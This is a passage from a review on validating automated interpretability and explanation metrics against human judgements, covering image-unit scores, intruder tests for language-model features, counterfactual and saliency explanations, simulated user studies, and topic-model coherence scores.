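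Despite the paper's title, the method uses human judgements in several places. DreamSim's developers adjusted it to match people's judgements of which images look alike. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the constant 0.16 using human scores for 5% of the tested units (about 38). This constant mainly spreads the scores over the same range as people's, so it probably has little effect on which units score higher. The validation relied entirely on people, including the 236 new participants.

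This work doesn't have to be repeated for each new unit, so Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower (correlation about −0.5).

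Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average MIS was already above chance before training, when many units seemed to respond to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. Because the average was above chance before training, a moderately high MIS is not evidence that a unit has learned anything.

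### An earlier version with a weaker model of human vision

The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had already simulated the forced-choice task with LPIPS, one of the older measures. Their program ignored the weakly activating examples and chose whichever new image was closest to any one of the nine strongly activating ones.

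In the two earliest of four tested parts of ResNet-50, LPIPS predicted people's choices moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement was weaker in the two later parts. This may be because LPIPS mostly compares visual patterns, whereas people may recognise that two images show the same kind of object even if they look different.

Klindt and colleagues therefore focused on an early layer, but they changed other things between validating the method and using it. Their simulated participant often scored close to 100%, so they switched to an *interpretability index*, the average similarity between a unit's five most activating images. They also applied the index to a ResNet-50 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, whereas the human answers were about one trained on ImageNet. Their main finding was that certain combinations of neurons had a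 higher index than single neurons. The human data covered only single neurons, so this finding depends on a different score, a different network and a kind of feature that no participant had judged.

### Finding the intruder among texts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, developed a comparable test for language models. Detection and fuzzing scores depend on a written description, so a low score may mean that the description is poor even though the feature is easy to understand. *Intruder detection* avoids this by leaving out the description. An evaluator sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and picks the one that does not, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The software marks the active words in the four texts and random words in the intruder.

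The test covered 56 features from sparse autoencoders trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Human judges found the intruder in 65% of trials on average, and in 78% when the other four texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activity. The rank correlation between the human judges' scores and those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, was 0.85. Claude mostly scored lower than the human judges, which Paulo and Belrose see as a sign that language models do not rely on convoluted patterns that people would miss.

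The human judges were the researchers themselves, who knew how the test worked, including that the marks in the intruder were random. A text with marks on "of" and "blue" might stand out even if the judge has no idea what the feature responds to. Claude could have used the same clue, so some of the agreement may have nothing to do with understanding the features.

A smaller comparison covered 40 features, with only three to five trials each. The two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. These rough estimates suggest that a language model's agreement with people can depend heavily on which person takes the test. Language models may also agree with each other more than with people. Claude's scores correlated at 0.91 with those of another model, QwQ 32B, but at 0.84 with the human scores by the same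 measure. Checking one language model against the other would therefore have made both look more reliable.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs much less computation and uses nearly the same formula as the MIS. It compares texts by the similarity of their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a small language model produces to represent each text. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder scores. They suspect that the embeddings reflect the general subject of a text and give too little weight to the word that activates the feature. So a formula that works well for images can work poorly for text if the similarity measure doesn't capture what activates the feature.

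They consider human evaluation the gold standard and call language-model judges "valid only insofar as their judgments correlate strongly with those of humans". This follows from their definition, under which a feature is interpretable if a person can intuitively understand it well enough to tell active texts from inactive ones. Under that definition, agreement between language models alone cannot validate a score. But the definition doesn't specify how strong the correlation with human judgments has to be, or whether two researchers who designed the test can represent other people.

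#### A small check in 2026

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) ran a human check on a different kind of explanation. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. RouterInterp describes in plain language which words go to which expert. To grade a description, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna uses it to judge whether the marked words in a text went to the expert it describes.

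Two people and the language model GPT-5.6 Luna judged the same 150 texts, which covered 25 experts in one layer of the model gpt-oss-20b. The two people agreed with each other on 81% of the texts, while people and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on 86%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.49 between the two people and 0.60 between people and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Lasy and colleagues conclude that the language model is a practical substitute for a human judge. The check supports this for the narrow task of applying a written description to a text, at least in the layer they tested. But the two people agreed with each other only moderately, so agreeing with a person as often as they did is not a very demanding standard. The judges also did not have to learn or remember the descriptions, each of which combines information from up to 45 features.

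### Metrics that failed to predict people's ratings

Most explanation metrics measure a property that researchers assume people will value, such as changing few inputs, rather than imitating a human judge. Liedeker and colleagues tested this assumption for counterfactual explanations. The final sample of 167 people rated 85 explanations of predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The questions asked, for example, whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. People who answered one question favourably tended to do the same on the others, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five answers.

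Besides completeness, the metrics measured how many inputs changed, how large the changes were, how close the altered case was to real data, how unrelated the changed inputs were, and how confidently two classifiers agreed on the new prediction. The seventh was the *trust score*:

trust score = distance to the nearest cases of any other class / distance to the nearest cases of the predicted class

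Only the trust score had a significant correlation with the average rating, at 0.31, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. The correlations for the other six metrics were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results also varied between datasets. When the changed inputs were less related to one another, several of the ratings were lower in the mushroom dataset but higher in the obesity dataset. In the heart disease dataset, no metric had a significant relationship with the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the metrics, using several kinds of model, but even the best kind did worse on average than predicting the mean rating every time.

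It is unclear which explanations people preferred. The answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so lower numbers were better. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the correlations as if higher numbers were better, but they do not mention reversing the scale. If they did not reverse it, explanations with higher trust scores received worse ratings. The correlations would be just as weak, but a developer who used them to improve explanations could make the wrong change.

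The study could easily have missed weaker relationships. With only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 within one dataset, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Individual raters agreed little with one another, and even their averages were only modestly reliable, which limits how well any metric could predict them. Without an estimate of that limit, we cannot tell how much of the difference between 0.31 here and 0.80 for the MIS is due to the metrics.

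Ratings may also have been the wrong measure to compare the metrics against. Experiments with placebic explanations found that people can be about as satisfied with an explanation that contains no information as with a useful one. Participants in this study did not have to use an explanation to predict the classifier's decisions. A counterfactual that changes one input might be easier to learn from than one that changes five, even if people rate them equally. The study is good evidence that these metrics cannot replace a satisfaction survey, but it does not show how well they predict understanding.

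#### When the human test measures something else

*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) measured people's performance instead of their ratings and still found a mismatch. Its 62 participants saw photographs of angry and happy faces in which only some pixels were visible. A saliency method had ranked the pixels by their importance to a classifier, and the visible share grew from the top 5% to the top 60%. Participants recognised the emotion most accurately when Guided Backpropagation had chosen the pixels. Layerwise relevance propagation came second and the plain gradient last.

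Biessmann and Refiano then gave the partly hidden faces to the classifier. Its accuracy did not clearly rank the three methods, and the gradient sometimes did best. They conclude that metrics calculated without people do not reflect how useful an explanation is to people.

But participants could do this task without understanding the classifier, because they were shown part of a face and asked to choose the emotion from a set of buttons. Guided Backpropagation may have won because it drew the clearest face. It tends to trace edges even when the network's weights are randomised, and the outline of a mouth is easier to recognise than scattered pixels. The classifier was also only about 59% accurate on these two emotions, so its predictions were a poor basis for ranking the methods.

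Guided Backpropagation, the most helpful method, had another apparent drawback in that people made the same mistakes as the classifier somewhat more often when using it. Biessmann and Refiano describe this as people following a mistaken prediction because the explanation was intuitive, but the interface did not display the prediction. People also chose "I don't know" less often with this method, which gave them more chances to match the classifier's mistakes by coincidence.

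### Simulated user studies

A simulated participant can also learn its task from examples. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues call this approach Sim Evals. The researcher chooses a question that users will have to answer and prepares many cases, each with the correct answer and the information a participant would see. A machine-learning model, called the agent, trains on some of the cases and answers the rest. The researcher repeats this for each kind of explanation and compares the agents' accuracy.

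Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three questions:

- **Prediction:** What will the model predict for this person?
- **Direction:** Will the model's output rise if a particular input increases?
- **Data fault:** Did the training data contain a particular error? Chen and colleagues had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age.

The table gives the agents' accuracy in the largest setting tested for each question. The human results for prediction come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two questions, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people for each condition.

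| Question | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| Prediction | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| Prediction | None | 89% | 71% |
| Direction | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| Direction | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| Direction | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| Direction | None | 60% | 49% |
| Data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| Data fault | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| Data fault | LIME | 76% | 48% |
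| Data fault | None | 67% | 41% |

The explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most on every question. The best method depended on the question. LIME was the only one that clearly helped with direction, but SHAP and GAM were much better for finding the data fault. A single usefulness score for each method would have hidden this difference. SHAP's poor result on direction fits the theorem that Shapley values need not show how a model responds to small changes.

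Small differences between agents did not carry over to people. On the direction question, the agent was five percentage points more accurate with SHAP than without an explanation. People were seven points less accurate with SHAP, but that difference was not statistically significant. An agent can learn to use weak statistical patterns that people don't notice, and in principle it could learn to use an explanation that nobody can read.

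Chen and colleagues intend the method to help researchers decide which explanations to include in a user study, not to replace the study. An agent's failure is more informative here than its success. If an agent cannot find the answer after training on 1,000 cases, most people probably can't either, unless they have relevant knowledge that the agent lacks. If the agent succeeds, the explanation contains the necessary information, but people may still be unable to use it.

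### What happened with topic models

Research on *topic models* has a longer history of replacing human tests with a metric. These models summarise a large collection of texts as a set of topics, each represented by a list of words, such as "station, line, bridge, railway, trains" for one topic from Wikipedia. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes how the evaluation of these models changed.

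Developers originally judged topic models by how well they predicted unseen text. In 2009 Chang and colleagues compared this measure with a human test called *word intrusion*, which later inspired intruder detection. A participant sees several words from a topic and one word that does not belong, such as "casualties" among "painting", "painter" and "poems". If people can easily spot the intruder, the other words probably express a recognisable idea. Chang and colleagues found that models that predicted text better tended to have topics that people found harder to understand.

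Researchers then looked for an automated score that did agree with people. The usual choice, called NPMI, measures how often a topic's words occur near each other in a large reference collection. For two words w and v, it is

log[P(w, v) / (P(w) × P(v))] / −log P(w, v)

P(w) is the probability that a short stretch of text contains w, and P(w, v) is the probability that it contains both w and v. If each word occurs in 1% of stretches and both occur together in 0.5%, the score is log(50) / −log(0.005), or 0.74. If the words occur independently, the score is zero. A topic's score combines the scores for all pairs of its top words.

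In 2014 Lau and colleagues reported that automated scores for topic models agreed with human tests, particularly when they averaged the scores over all of a model's topics. Developers then largely stopped testing topic models on people. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on newer topic models that use neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation.

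#### Testing the old score on new models

Hoyle and colleagues compared an older model, LDA, with two neural ones, D-VAE and ETM, on articles from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the version with the highest NPMI, as a developer might. At least 15 people then rated each topic or looked for the intruder among its words.

NPMI ranked D-VAE clearly first and LDA second. In the human results, D-VAE did better on word intrusion but LDA did better on the ratings, so there was no clear winner. Across individual topics, the correlation between NPMI and the human scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. Hoyle and colleagues also drew pairs of random sets of 50 topics and treated each set as if it came from a different model. Even with the most accurate automated scores, about one in five of the significant differences had no matching difference in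 the human results.

One reason was that NPMI favours obscure topics. The topic "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" scored 0.46, compared with 0.27 for the railway topic, because the words about fungi rarely occur apart. Participants said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% for D-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose considerably.

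Part of the disagreement may have come from the human test, since a biologist might find the fungus topic clear. In another topic, which contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", only 23% of participants found the intruder, though the words make sense together to someone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings. But automated scores still exaggerated the differences between models after the exclusions, so participants' vocabulary did not explain all of the disagreement.

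The earlier validation could have failed for several reasons. Neural models produced different kinds of topics, and some had higher NPMI scores than any that Lau and colleagues had tested. Some of these models also use word representations mathematically related to NPMI, which could raise the score without making the topics more useful to a reader. Developers had also spent years choosing models by this score, and Hoyle and colleagues suggest that this may have made it less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts when a measure becomes a target. Their experiment does not separate these causes. The original human data may also have been too small, since it had eight judges per topic and Hoyle and colleagues calculate that at least 15 were necessary.

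Researchers have since built new substitutes with language models. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024) compares a topic model's words for each document with words from a language model, and checks how much the score changes when people supply the words instead. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle and Boyd-Graber (2025) first designed a new human test in which participants read texts that a topic model had grouped together, worked out what they had in common and decided which other texts fitted. This is closer to how researchers use topic models in practice. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a single human annotator on this test. This agreement could also fail for a future kind of topic model.

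### Using a validated measure on new models

The MIS faces some of the same risks. Its human data come from nine models, but Zimmermann and colleagues used it to rank 835. The test with 236 participants showed that the score works on new units, but those units came from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which were already among the nine. We have less reason to trust a small difference between two models outside the nine, especially since the averages for all 835 lie between 0.80 and 0.91.

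Choosing units by their score is safer than training a network to raise it. Suppose the automated and human scores have a correlation *r* and a roughly straight-line relationship. Then

expected human score = r × automated score

if we measure both in standard deviations above their averages. A unit two standard deviations above average on the MIS should be about 1.6 above average for people, since *r* is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.4, like that of NPMI in 2021, the expected human score would be only 0.8 above average. In both cases, selecting high-scoring units still helps, as long as they resemble the units that people tested.

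Zimmermann and colleagues hope to develop a version of the MIS that networks can optimise directly during training. The score's correlation with human judgements may not hold in that setting, because training changes the units being scored. DreamSim, the similarity measure behind the score, consists of neural networks that make errors, and training could produce units whose most activating images DreamSim rates as similar but people do not. The score would then rise without the units becoming easier to understand. Nobody has yet tested whether the agreement with people holds under such training.

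Researchers could test the automated score without having people judge every unit. If they used as many units and answers per model as the 2023 forced-choice study and paid the same rate, the accepted answers for one newly trained model would cost about $180. They could repeat the test whenever they changed how they trained the network, and stop relying on the automated score if it rose while the human score did not.
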